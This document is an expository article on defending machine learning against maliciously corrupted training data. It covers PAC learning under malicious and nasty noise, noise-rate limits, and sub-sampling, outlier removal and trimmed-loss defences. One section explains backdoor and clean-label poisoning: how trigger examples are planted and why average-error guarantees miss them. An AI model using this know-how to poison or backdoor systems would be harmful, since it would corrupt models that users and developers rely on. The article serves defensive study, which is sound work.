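# Sub-sampling, outlier removal and trimmed loss as defences against malicious training data

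## Malicious noise and three ways to defend against it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. Anyone who can add or alter training examples can change the resulting model without touching its code. Developers often give outsiders this chance by collecting data from sources they do not control, because gathering and labelling data is slow and costly. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on such attacks and the defences against them. The real cases it lists include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive statements from the people who talked to it.

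Three classical defences try to limit the harm from bad examples that nobody has yet identified. Sub-sampling means training on many small random subsets in the hope that at least one contains no bad example. Outlier removal means deleting points that look anomalous. Trimmed loss means ignoring the examples that the model fits worst.

### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, each example in the training set pairs an input x, described by d numbers called features, with a label y. For a spam filter, x might be the word counts of a message and y whether the message is spam. The learning algorithm, or learner, outputs a hypothesis, a rule that predicts a label for any input. A loss function scores each prediction, for instance as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, or as the squared difference between prediction and label when the label is a number. Empirical risk minimisation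 means choosing the hypothesis with the smallest average loss on the training set.

Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is a standard account of when learning succeeds. As Servedio (2025) describes it in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, one rule from a known class of candidates, the target, labels the examples correctly. Inputs arrive independently from a distribution D that the learner does not know. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from D. Given an error limit ε and a failure probability δ, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. In the original "distribution-free" version, it must do this for every D and every target in the class.

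*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates the model with a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by sight after a training period of searching every traveller. If officials want to be 98% sure that the training produces at least 80% accuracy, δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.2. Suppose the officer considers N possible rules and adopts any one that agrees with all m searches. A rule with error above ε agrees with a single search with probability less than 1 − ε, and with all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m searches is below N·e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ), which is 55 searches for 1,000 candidate rules.

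The argument requires a rule that agrees with every example, but Angluin and Laird point out that one wrong example can leave no such rule in the class. A natural fix is to choose the rule with the fewest disagreements, which is empirical risk minimisation with the 0-or-1 loss. A bad example can then add at most one disagreement to any rule's count. Squared loss has no such cap, so a single bad example can ruin the fit.

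### What one bad point can do

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, start from five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29. Taking the mean is a case of empirical risk minimisation, because the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the data. If somebody types 63.1 in place of 6.31, the mean jumps to 17.65. Changing one of n values by some amount shifts the mean by that amount divided by n, so a single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far. The median, the middle value, is 6.28 both before and after the error.

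Statisticians measure this difference by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of n values it is 1/n, which is close to zero in a large sample. For the median it is about 50%, and no estimator of this kind can do better, because the clean data have to be in the majority. The concept goes back to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, consider it very pessimistic because it describes only the worst case. They instead measure how many observations have to change to move an estimate by a set amount. One changed value can always move the mean by any amount. In the example above, one changed value can move the median by at most 0.03, two by at most 0.06, and three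 by any amount.

Least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising the sum of the squared residuals (the vertical distances from the points to the line), has the same weakness. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars in one cluster against their temperature. Most of the stars lie along a band that slopes upward, but four giant stars lie far from it and make the least-squares line slope downward. The giants are then hard to identify from their residuals, because they are no further from the line than some of the ordinary stars are.

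Rousseeuw and Hubert call this masking, and it also undermines the most familiar outlier test, which computes a z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and flags anything beyond, say, 2.5. The mistyped 63.1 scores only 1.79 because it pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. No value in a sample of five can score higher, since the maximum for n values is (n − 1)/√n. A score built from the median and the typical distance to the median gives 1277.5 for the same point. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) describes more generally how methods that first fit all the data, and then delete what looks wrong, can fail. In one of its examples, a synthetic set of 75 points, the ten outliers have least-squares residuals too small to stand out.

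### Malicious noise and its relatives

*Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) considers errors that an adversary chooses to do the most damage, which are harder to handle than accidental ones such as typing errors. Each training example is a correct one from D with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, the adversary supplies it and can choose any input and any label. This is called malicious noise, and η is the noise rate. In a training set of 1,000 examples with η = 0.05, the adversary controls about 50 but cannot choose which 50.

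*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, gives the formal definition of malicious noise. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target, the distribution, the noise rate and the current internal state of the learning algorithm. The only things it does not know are the learner's future coin flips and the clean examples still to arrive, and Kearns and Li add that their results hold even if it knows these too. They assumed so strong an adversary partly because faulty hardware or a bad transmission line can corrupt data in ways that fit no simple statistical model, and an algorithm that can handle the worst case can handle these errors too.

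The learner's success, however, is measured only on fresh, correctly labelled examples from D. Kearns and Li stress that they are not asking the learner to "fit the noise", so reproducing the corrupted examples does not count towards its success.

Random label noise is much milder than malicious noise. In Angluin and Laird's version, the inputs are unchanged and each label flips independently with probability η. Learning remains possible for any η below one half, given enough examples. A rule with true error r disagrees with a noisy example with probability r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + r(1 − 2η). The target has r = 0, so it disagrees least often. Any rule with error above ε has a disagreement probability more than ε(1 − 2η) higher than the target's, and a large enough sample reveals this gap.

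An adversary can close that gap by concentrating its examples. Suppose one type of input makes up 4% of the clean distribution, and an adversary with η = 0.05 uses its whole share for copies of that input with the wrong label. Those copies then make up about 5% of the training set, while correctly labelled examples of the same input make up about 3.8%. A learner that counts disagreements will fit the wrong labels and err on 4% of clean data.

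Two other models differ from malicious noise in what the adversary may change. Under adversarial label noise, usually studied as agnostic learning, the adversary decides which labels are wrong but cannot alter the inputs, which still follow their natural distribution. As Servedio describes it, the learner must find a rule whose error is within ε of that of the best rule in the class. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced the second model, nasty noise, in 2002. In the definition Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) give in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, the adversary looks at the whole clean data set, chooses which examples to corrupt, and replaces them with whatever it likes. Only the number of replacements is random, with the same distribution as under malicious noise. The nasty adversary can therefore remove the most informative examples, such as the few close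 to the boundary between two classes. A malicious adversary can, roughly, only add bad examples to a random sample of good ones, so nasty noise is at least as hard to learn from. Blanc and colleagues also describe an intermediate model, strong malicious noise, in which the adversary sees all the data but chance still determines which examples it may replace.

### What each defence assumes

Sub-sampling relies on some small subset being clean. At a noise rate of η, a random subset of m examples is clean with probability (1 − η)^m. When η is 5%, that is about 36% for 20 examples, 0.6% for 100, and effectively zero for 1,000. Repeated drawing is therefore practical only if the learner needs few examples. The defender must also identify a model trained on a clean subset, normally by testing every candidate on further data, part of which the adversary also controls.

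Outlier removal relies on bad points looking unusual. The robust score that exposed the mistyped measurement is a simple case. With many features, the defender has to consider in which directions a point might be extreme, and masking is harder to rule out by eye. An adversary who knows the test can place bad points among the good ones. For example, an ordinary email with the wrong label has normal features. Outlier removal can also delete good points that look unusual. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating such points before deleting them, and the giant stars in their example were correct observations of a different kind of star.

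Trimmed loss assumes that the model fits bad points poorly. It descends from Peter Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares, which fits a line to a fixed number of points, chosen to give the smallest sum of squared residuals. On the star data, this recovers the upward slope and leaves the four giants far from the line, where they are easy to see. The difficulty is that the model determines which examples have a high loss, but is itself fitted to the examples that stay in. A procedure that starts from a badly poisoned model may therefore throw out good examples and keep the poison. Even a good starting point does not help against a bad example that the model can fit easily.

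### What a tolerated fraction depends on

A claim that a method tolerates 10% bad data means little without the target error, the data distribution and the computing time.

The median tolerates corruption of almost half the data in the sense of the breakdown point, which means only that the estimate stays bounded. PAC learning has a stricter requirement, that the learner reach a target error ε. Under malicious noise, this is possible only if the noise rate stays below ε/(1 + ε), or about 9% for a target error of 10%.

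The distribution matters because a distribution-free guarantee has to hold even for the worst-case distribution. Servedio reports that several algorithms for learning halfspaces (linear classifiers, which label a point by the side of a hyperplane it falls on) withstand more malicious noise than Kearns and Li's general-purpose method when the data come from a restricted family, such as uniform or log-concave distributions. A log-concave distribution, such as the bell curve, has a density whose logarithm is a concave function. Without such a restriction, he says, it seems quite hard to improve on the general method for any interesting class of rules.

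Blanc and colleagues recall that a learner with unlimited computing time needs no special defence against malicious or nasty noise. It can search through every rule in the class for the one that agrees with the most examples, and its error will be proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This search is plain empirical risk minimisation with a loss of 0 or 1, and it is usually infeasible. Even the modest class of conjunctions over d yes-or-no features ("contains this word and lacks that one") has 3^d rules, which for 100 features is about 5 × 10^47. Much of the theory is therefore about finding algorithms that get near the same error in a feasible time.

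### Raising overall error and attacking particular inputs

All the guarantees so far concern average error on clean data, but poisoners do not always aim to raise that average. Cinà and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to raise a model's error on clean test inputs in general, from attacks on chosen inputs. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the system useless to its legitimate users, which security researchers call an availability violation. Targeted poisoning is an integrity violation, because it causes mistakes on a specific set of inputs while the system otherwise works normally. In a backdoor attack, those inputs are the ones that contain a particular pattern, called a trigger. The attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and gives them all a chosen label, and the trained model then assigns that label to any input containing the trigger.

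In each case the attacker may change only the labels (label-flip poisoning), or change the inputs so slightly that a human checker would still approve their labels (clean-label poisoning).

A PAC guarantee offers little protection against an attack on chosen inputs. A spam filter with a 1% error rate meets a 1% target even if all its mistakes fall on messages from a single sender. A model with a backdoor can have almost no measurable error, since inputs with the trigger hardly ever occur in the clean distribution. Kearns and Li remark that a learner may ignore very rare inputs because they contribute negligible error. That is reasonable when inputs occur naturally, but an attacker with a trigger can produce those rare inputs on demand. Trimmed loss assumes that poisoned examples have unusually high loss, which also looks doubtful here. Once a model has learned the link between the trigger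 and the label, it fits the poisoned examples well, and their loss need not stand out.

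## The highest noise rate any learner can tolerate

Once the rate of malicious noise reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε, however much data and computing time it has. Kearns and Li proved this for nearly every class of rules of interest. At that noise rate, an adversary can make two different targets produce the same training data, and the learner can only guess between them. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) still presents this technique, which Kearns and Li called the method of induced distributions, as the standard way to prove that a learning task is impossible under malicious noise.

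### Two rules and four inputs

The proof needs two rules from the class and four inputs: one that both rules label positive, one that neither does, one that only the first does, and one that only the second does. Suppose a spam filter has to learn one of two rules. The "winner" rule flags every message that contains the word "winner", and the "prize" rule flags every message that contains "prize". The four inputs are a message with both words, one with neither, one with only "winner", and one with only "prize".

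In Kearns and Li's version of the model, the learner draws positive and negative examples from two separate sources. The adversary controls a fraction η of the draws from each source, and the learner must keep its error below ε on each class. Since the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, the proof can choose a difficult one. If the target is the "winner" rule, a clean positive example contains "winner" but not "prize" with probability ε and both words with probability 1 − ε. A clean negative example contains "prize" but not "winner" with probability ε and neither word with probability 1 − ε. If the target is the "prize" rule, the two single-word messages swap places.

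The adversary imitates whichever rule is not the target. When the target is the "winner" rule, it inserts the "prize"-only message whenever it controls a draw from the positive source, and the "winner"-only message whenever it controls a draw from the negative source. The positive source then returns the "winner"-only message with probability (1 − η)ε, the message with both words with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε), and the "prize"-only message with probability η. When the target is the "prize" rule, the two single-word messages swap probabilities. The two targets therefore produce identical data when η = (1 − η)ε, that is, when η = ε/(1 + ε).

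For a target error of 10%, this noise rate is 1/11, or 0.0909, and the positive source behaves as follows.

| Message | Clean data, "winner" rule true | Data received | Clean data, "prize" rule true | Data received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "winner" | 0.1 | 0.0909 | 0 | 0.0909 |
| Both words | 0.9 | 0.818 | 0.9 | 0.818 |
| Only "prize" | 0 | 0.0909 | 0.1 | 0.0909 |

The numbers are the same for the negative source, except that the message with neither word replaces the message with both. More data cannot help, because the learner draws from the same two distributions whichever rule is true.

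A good hypothesis for the "winner" target must flag the "winner"-only message and pass the "prize"-only one, since misclassifying either adds ε to its error. For the "prize" target, it must do the opposite. No hypothesis can do both, so an algorithm that succeeds with probability 1 − δ on one target fails with at least that probability on the other. An adversary with a noise rate above ε/(1 + ε) can use the same strategy by supplying clean examples often enough to lower its effective rate to that value.

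A learner that uses only positive examples can tolerate much less noise. For conjunctions over d features, Kearns and Li put the limit at ε/(d − 1), which is about 0.1% for 100 features and a target error of 10%. Suppose the target requires just one feature to be present, and the learner has to find out which. Of the d inputs that each lack exactly one feature, all but one are positive, and the clean data can spread a total probability of ε evenly over these positive inputs. The adversary then only has to supply the remaining input about as often as each of the others appears to make all d possible targets look the same. A learner that accepts all d inputs is wrong about one of them, and the negative examples used to test it may consist entirely of that input.

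### Minimising disagreements

Kearns and Li also proved a matching positive result. Suppose η is below ε/4 and the learner finds a hypothesis that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the examples from each source. With a large enough sample, that hypothesis has error below ε with high probability, whatever the adversary did.

The proof is a counting argument much like the one for the customs officer. In the worst case, a rule whose error on positive examples is at least ε agrees with every example the adversary supplies. It still disagrees with a draw from the positive source with probability at least (1 − η)ε ≥ 3ε/4, so the expected number of disagreements in m draws is at least 3εm/4. To pass the test with only εm/2, the rule would have to fall a third below its expected count. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for counts of independent events, limits the probability of this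 to e^(−εm/24). If there are N rules in the class, the chance that any bad one passes is at most N·e^(−εm/24), and about (24/ε)·ln(2N/δ) examples from each source make it small enough. The target itself almost always passes, because it disagrees only with corrupted examples. There are fewer than εm/4 of these on average, and the target would fail only if there were about εm/2.

For conjunctions over 100 features, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 27,000 from each source, compared with about 1,130 in total for the noise-free formula. For infinite classes, such as halfspaces, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V replaces the logarithm of N. V is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way, and it equals d + 1 for halfspaces.

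The factor of four between ε/4 and the ceiling comes from keeping the proof simple. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, recalls that empirical risk minimisation reaches an error of about η/(1 − η), which is the best possible for an ordinary hypothesis. In a very large sample, the target disagrees with at most a fraction η of the examples, so the rule that empirical risk minimisation picks, which has the fewest disagreements, does no worse. If that rule has a true error of r, it disagrees with at least (1 − η)r of the sample, counting clean examples alone. Hence r is at most η/(1 − η), which is below ε exactly when η is below ε/(1 + ε). Given enough data and time, empirical risk minimisation therefore works at any noise rate below the ceiling.

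### Close to the ceiling

The amount of data needed rises steeply as the noise rate approaches the ceiling. Let Δ be the distance below the ceiling, so that η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ. In the spam example with the "winner" rule as the target, the two single-word messages' shares of the positive examples now differ by (1 + ε)Δ. In m draws, the two counts differ by about Δm, while chance alone moves each count by about √(εm). The difference exceeds this random variation only when m is larger than about ε/Δ². With a target error of 10%, a noise rate one percentage point below the ceiling requires roughly 1,000 examples, and a rate a tenth of a point below it requires roughly 100,000.

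Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors proved in 1999 that no algorithm can avoid this growth. Every learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + V/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements can take about Vε/Δ² examples, so it is not the most efficient way to use scarce data.

The same paper showed that the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε) applies only to deterministic hypotheses, which always give the same label to the same input. A randomised hypothesis may toss a coin each time, which amounts to outputting a probability. In the spam example, a hypothesis that flags each single-word message with probability one half has an error of ε/2 whichever rule is true, so it meets the target. Kearns and Li say that their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but the argument with four inputs does not extend to such hypotheses.

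A similar argument also gives a limit for randomised hypotheses. Suppose two rules disagree on inputs with a total probability of 2ε, and the adversary supplies those inputs with the wrong label exactly as often as they arrive with the right one. This requires η = 2ε(1 − η), or η = 2ε/(1 + 2ε), and again the learner cannot tell which rule is true. On each disputed input, the hypothesis's chances of being wrong under the two rules add up to one. Its overall error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least 2ε, so one of them is at least ε. For a target error of 10%, the limit is 16.7% instead of 9.1%.

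Servedio gives the limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε) and credits it to Kearns and Li, whose own theorem gives ε/(1 + ε). Both limits are correct. No hypothesis of any kind can be guaranteed to work above 2ε/(1 + 2ε), but between the two limits a randomised hypothesis can succeed where a deterministic one may not.

Learners could not reach the higher limit with a practical amount of data until much later. The limit on error is ½·η/(1 − η), half of what a deterministic hypothesis can achieve. Blanc reports that Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors could approach it only with a sample larger than the whole set of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension V, they reached 6/7 of the deterministic error and asked whether this could be improved. Blanc's algorithm comes within any chosen margin γ of the limit for every class of finite VC dimension, using on the order of V/γ² examples.

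Blanc's learner looks for a hypothesis with low error on every subset of the right size that some rule in the class fits perfectly. The clean data form one of these subsets, so the hypothesis does well on them without the learner identifying which examples are clean. The hypothesis is a random mixture of majority votes, each taken among at most seven rules from the class. Blanc shows that a mixture of single rules would not always be enough.

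Randomised hypotheses have an advantage only when some inputs occur often. In the spam example, each single-word message had probability ε, and a deterministic hypothesis had to be right every time that message appeared or wrong every time. If no single input has much weight, Blanc can convert a randomised hypothesis into a deterministic one with about the same error. The stricter ceiling is therefore a worst case, and it need not apply to data in which hardly anything repeats.

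### What is possible and what is efficient

The results so far allow the learner unlimited time to find the rule with the fewest disagreements. Blanc's algorithm is efficient only if some subroutine can do this search quickly, and nobody knows a fast one for many classes. Kearns and Li traced the difficulty for conjunctions to the set cover problem, where each set in a collection has a weight and the task is to choose sets that together contain every element and have the smallest total weight.

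This becomes a learning problem if each set corresponds to one feature. Each element gives a negative example in which a feature is 0 if its set contains the element and 1 otherwise. A conjunction that requires certain features to be 1 rejects this example exactly when at least one of the corresponding sets contains the element, so if it rejects every negative example, its sets form a cover. Each set gives a positive example in which that set's feature is 0 and all the others are 1, with a frequency proportional to the set's weight. The conjunction wrongly rejects this example exactly when it uses that feature, so the share of positive examples it gets wrong is proportional to the total weight of the cover. Finding the conjunction with the fewest mistakes on the positive examples, among those that reject every negative one, is therefore the same as finding the minimum-weight cover.

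From this, Kearns and Li showed that an efficient learner that outputs conjunctions and tolerates a noise rate of ε/r would yield an efficient method for finding covers with at most 2r times the minimum total weight. The best method they knew was a greedy one that repeatedly adds the set with the lowest weight per newly covered element. It guarantees only a total weight within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, so the gap can grow with the number of elements. A conjunction learner that tolerated a noise rate within a constant factor of the ceiling would therefore have been a breakthrough on a long-studied problem.

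The connection is also useful in the other direction. Kearns and Li built a version of the greedy method into an efficient learner for conjunctions that use at most s of the d features. It tolerates a noise rate on the order of ε/(s·log((s log d)/ε)), which depends mainly on s and very little on d. They then showed that, for any class of rules, if an efficient algorithm can always get within a factor r of the minimum number of disagreements, an efficient learner can tolerate a noise rate of ε/(8r). Conversely, an efficient learner that tolerates ε/r and outputs rules from the class yields an algorithm that gets within a factor of 2r of the minimum.

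A later theorem gives stronger evidence that the search is hard. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that even when some conjunction fits 99% of a set of examples, finding a halfspace (a linear classifier) that fits 51% of them is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for this task would therefore give fast algorithms for a huge range of problems that seem to have none. Giving every example the more common label already gets at least 50% right, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can gain almost nothing. Conjunctions are a special case of halfspaces, so the theorem also shows that widening the search from conjunctions to all halfspaces doesn't avoid the difficulty.

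The theorem leaves open whether a learner could succeed efficiently by using a richer kind of hypothesis. But Servedio reports that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions, whatever kind of hypothesis it outputs, would also solve the noise-free problem of learning several conjunctions joined by "or". Valiant raised that problem in 1984, and no efficient algorithm for it is known. The fastest agnostic learner for conjunctions that Servedio lists takes time exponential in roughly the square root of d.

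Some classes have no such gap, including symmetric functions, whose label depends only on how many of the d features are 1. To learn one, Kearns and Li count the positive and negative examples for each possible number of 1s and predict the majority label. This is fast, needs about as many examples as learning without noise, and tolerates a noise rate of up to ε/8, which is within a constant factor of the ceiling. Diochnos teaches the same contrast, with symmetric functions as the easy case for empirical risk minimisation and conjunctions as the hard one.

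Kearns and Li's efficient method for classes in general trains repeatedly on small samples, and it tolerates far less noise than the theoretical maximum. Efficient algorithms for halfspaces tolerate much more noise when the data meet certain assumptions, such as a margin between the two classes.

### When the adversary chooses what to replace

The highest tolerable rate is lower still for nasty noise, because the adversary can remove clean examples as well as add false ones. To make an input appear equally often with either label, a malicious adversary has to add as many mislabelled copies as there are clean ones, while a nasty adversary only has to relabel half of the clean copies. A nasty adversary that corrupts a fraction η of the data can therefore balance the labels of an input that makes up 2η of it. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed that the best error a deterministic hypothesis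 can guarantee is about 2η. A target error of 10% then allows 5% nasty noise, compared with 9.1% malicious noise.

Blanc worked out what randomised hypotheses can achieve here too. The table gives the best possible error for each kind of noise, with the value at a noise rate of 5% in brackets.

| Noise | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) (5.3%) | ½·η/(1 − η) (2.6%) |
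| Nasty, unknown distribution | 2η (10%) | 1.5η (7.5%) |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |
| Nasty, labels only | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |

A large enough sample of clean, unlabelled inputs lets the learner benefit from knowing the distribution, even without a full description of it. A developer who can trust the source of the inputs, but not the labels or the training set as a whole, could in principle gain from this. However, Blanc leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the lower error using only a subroutine for empirical risk minimisation.

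These figures don't account for computing time. Blanc and colleagues found that, for efficient algorithms, how malicious noise compares with nasty noise depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution.

For distribution-free learners, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. If an efficient algorithm learns a class to error ε under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm learns it under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of about ε(1 − η) + η. The main idea is to split each replacement into a deletion and an addition. The original learner already withstands additions. Deletions only change the distribution of the clean data, and a distribution-free learner must also work for the changed distribution. The extra η covers mistakes on the part of the distribution that the adversary deleted. Blanc later proved that no general conversion can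 make this extra error smaller.

The standard procedure for raising a learner's probability of success trains several models and picks one using held-out data. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail under nasty noise. The adversary sees the training data and the held-out data together, so the candidate models are no longer independent of each other or of the test used to choose among them. The same problem matters for any defence that selects a model this way. For the conversion, Blanc and colleagues replace the standard procedure with a more elaborate one that works.

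The equivalence between malicious and nasty noise fails when the distribution is fixed. Blanc and colleagues prove this for the uniform distribution, assuming that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and their existence is a basic assumption of cryptography. For any factor r, however large, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some constant rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

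Each rule in the class has a secret key. The labels of some inputs encode the key, with many inputs for each bit, and the labels of all other inputs look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can add examples that contradict the clean ones, but the learner can then detect that this part of the key is unreliable, because the same input appears with both labels. An error-correcting code can fill in many such gaps. However, the code words consist almost entirely of zeros, so a nasty adversary can replace the few examples that show a one with examples that show a zero. The data then looks the same for every key, and the learner cannot recover the right one.

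Many natural algorithms make no use of such contradictions. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm ignores contradictory examples if adding the same input to the training set twice, once with each label, never changes its output. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements is an example, because the pair adds exactly one disagreement to every rule. If an algorithm of this type tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, so the tolerable rates for the two kinds of noise differ by at most a factor of about two.

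The factor of two arises because a nasty adversary can replace a good example with a bad one using a single corruption, while a malicious adversary can do the same with two: it adds a contradictory copy that cancels the good example, then adds the bad one. Blanc and colleagues prove that the factor cannot be smaller in general, again assuming one-way functions. They describe the class behind the larger separation as artificial and know of no natural class for which ignoring contradictions makes a learner less tolerant of noise.

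## Kearns and Li's method of repeated small samples

A small random sample of a large data set may contain no corrupted examples, even when the full set contains many. Kearns and Li's method therefore runs any learner for clean data many times on small separate samples, tests every resulting hypothesis on further data, and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements with that data. It works for every distribution and treats the learner as a black box. If the learner needs s examples, the method tolerates malicious noise at a rate of about (ln s)/s, as long as this rate is no more than an eighth of the target error ε.

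### The algorithm

More exactly, s is the number of clean examples with which the learner reaches an error of at most ε/8 with probability at least 1/2. For an overall failure probability of δ, the method has three steps.

1. Draw r separate samples of s examples each, where r is just over 2s² ln(3/δ), and run the learner on each sample.
2. Draw a test sample of m = (24/ε) ln(3r/δ) further examples, and count how many of them each of the r hypotheses gets wrong.
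3. Output the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements.

All the examples, including the test sample, come from the same noisy source. The number of runs does not depend on the noise rate η, so the defender only needs assurance that η is low enough and does not have to estimate it. Kearns and Li take a test sample from each of their two sources, but the argument is the same for both.

The learner has to succeed only half the time because repetition makes up for the failures. A stricter requirement would raise the sample size s, and a larger sample is much less likely to be clean.

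### Why some run succeeds

A whole run is clean with probability (1 − η)^s. For small η this is close to e^(−ηs), which equals 1/s when η = (ln s)/s. The exact value is slightly lower, so Kearns and Li use the lower bound 1/s². This bound holds because 1 − x is at least e^(−2x) for any x between 0 and 1/2, and (ln s)/s never exceeds 0.37.

A clean run is a noise-free run, so with probability at least 1/2 it gives a hypothesis with error at most ε/8. Each run therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(2s²), whatever happened in the earlier runs. The chance that all r runs fail is at most (1 − 1/(2s²))^r, which is below e^(−r/(2s²)) and so below δ/3 for the chosen r.

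The adversary's knowledge of the learner does not help it here, because it controls a random subset of the examples and a clean run contains none of them.

### Why a noisy test is good enough

Most of the runs will include corrupted examples, and these runs may produce arbitrarily bad hypotheses. The learner can't tell which runs were clean, so it has to use a test sample to pick a good hypothesis, even though the adversary controls part of that sample too.

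A learner for clean data has no guarantee if even one of its s examples is wrong, so the training sample must be entirely clean. The test sample only has to be mostly clean, because one bad example changes a hypothesis's count of disagreements by at most one.

Suppose η is at most ε/8. A hypothesis with error at most ε/8 then disagrees with a test example with probability at most ε/8 + η ≤ ε/4, even if the adversary uses every example it controls against that hypothesis. A hypothesis with error at least ε disagrees with probability at least 3ε/4, as in the argument for minimising disagreements, so a threshold of ε/2 on the disagreement rate separates the two.

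The same Chernoff bound as before, applied to r hypotheses instead of N rules, shows that the chance that at least one bad hypothesis scores ε/2 or less is at most r·e^(−εm/24), which is δ/3 for the chosen m. A good hypothesis scores above ε/2 with smaller probability, at most e^(−εm/12). Adding these to the chance that no run succeeds bounds the whole method's failure probability by δ.

One test sample is enough for all r hypotheses, and its size grows only with the logarithm of r. The argument requires the hypotheses to be fixed before the test examples arrive, so that the clean test examples are a fair random sample for judging every hypothesis, including those the adversary influenced.

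### An example with 1% noise

Suppose η is 1% and the target error ε is 8%, so η = ε/8. The table compares a learner that needs 300 examples with one that needs 3,000.

| | s = 300 | s = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of corrupted examples in a run | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that a run is clean | 4.9% | 8 in 10^14 |
| Chance that a run succeeds | 2.45% | 4 in 10^14 |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of one success | 121 | about 75 trillion |
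| (ln s)/s | 1.9% | 0.27% |

With s = 300, the 121 runs use 36,300 training examples. (The general formula gives about 737,000 runs for δ = 0.05, because it uses the loose bound 1/s² and covers higher noise rates.) A test sample of 2,700 examples contains about 27 corrupted ones. On average, a good hypothesis, with an error of at most 1%, gets at most about 54 test examples wrong, while one with an error of 8% or more gets at least about 214 wrong.

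The method is useless when s = 3,000, because the noise rate is almost four times (ln s)/s and no feasible number of runs would include a clean one.

A sample of 3,000 is not large by the standards of learning theory. The learner has to reach an error of 1% with probability one half. If it adopts any rule consistent with its sample, the counting bound for N rules is s = 100 ln(2N) examples. By that bound, 300 examples are enough for only about ten rules, and 3,000 are enough for conjunctions over 26 features. A particular learner may need fewer, but at 1% noise the method suits only very simple classes.

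### What repetition gains

Blanc and colleagues point out that if the noise rate is far below 1/s, a single sample of s examples is probably clean, so the ordinary learner works without any defence. Repetition raises the tolerable rate from about 1/s to about (ln s)/s, an increase by a factor of ln s, which is 5.7 for s = 300 and 8.0 for s = 3,000.

More computing time cannot raise the tolerable noise rate much further. At a noise rate of k(ln s)/s, a run is clean with probability about 1/s^k, so the number of runs needed grows as s^k. A learner that needs s = 3,000 examples must make about 18,000 runs at a noise rate of 0.27%, but about 56 million at twice that rate. RANSAC, a method from computer vision, uses the same calculation but fits each model to only a handful of points.

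The rate tolerated for a class depends on how few examples a learner needs. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and co-authors had shown that every learner needs at least on the order of V/ε examples, where V is the VC dimension of the class. Kearns and Li conclude that the best rate their method can give is on the order of (ε/V) ln(V/ε).

For conjunctions over d features, the rate is (ε/d) ln(d/ε), which is a logarithmic factor higher than the limit for learners that use only positive examples. An earlier algorithm by Valiant roughly reached that limit. A decision list applies tests in a fixed order and labels an input according to the first test it passes. The rate for decision lists is on the order of ε/d^k, where k is the largest number of features in any one test. For halfspaces, *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) gives the rate as on the order of ε/d for any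 distribution.

These rates are far below the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε). Suppose a learner of halfspaces needs 8d/ε examples to reach an error of ε/8. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, s is then 8,000, and the method tolerates about 0.11% noise, compared with a ceiling of 9.1%. Even at that rate, it needs about 48,000 runs for a 95% chance of one success, or nearly 400 million examples if every run uses fresh data.

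The method does better when few features matter. Conjunctions that use at most q of the d features have a VC dimension on the order of q ln(1 + d/q), which grows slowly with d. Kearns and Li's greedy algorithm, based on set cover, also handles this class. Neither method is always better, but the greedy algorithm has the advantage when d is enormous compared with q. The defender can calculate in advance the rate of malicious error each method tolerates and choose the method with the higher rate.

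### Kannan's deterministic method for halfspaces

Ravi Kannan's algorithm for halfspaces tolerates noise of order ε/d without random sampling. Klivans and colleagues describe it as repeatedly finding a group of d + 1 examples that must include a corrupted one and removing the whole group.

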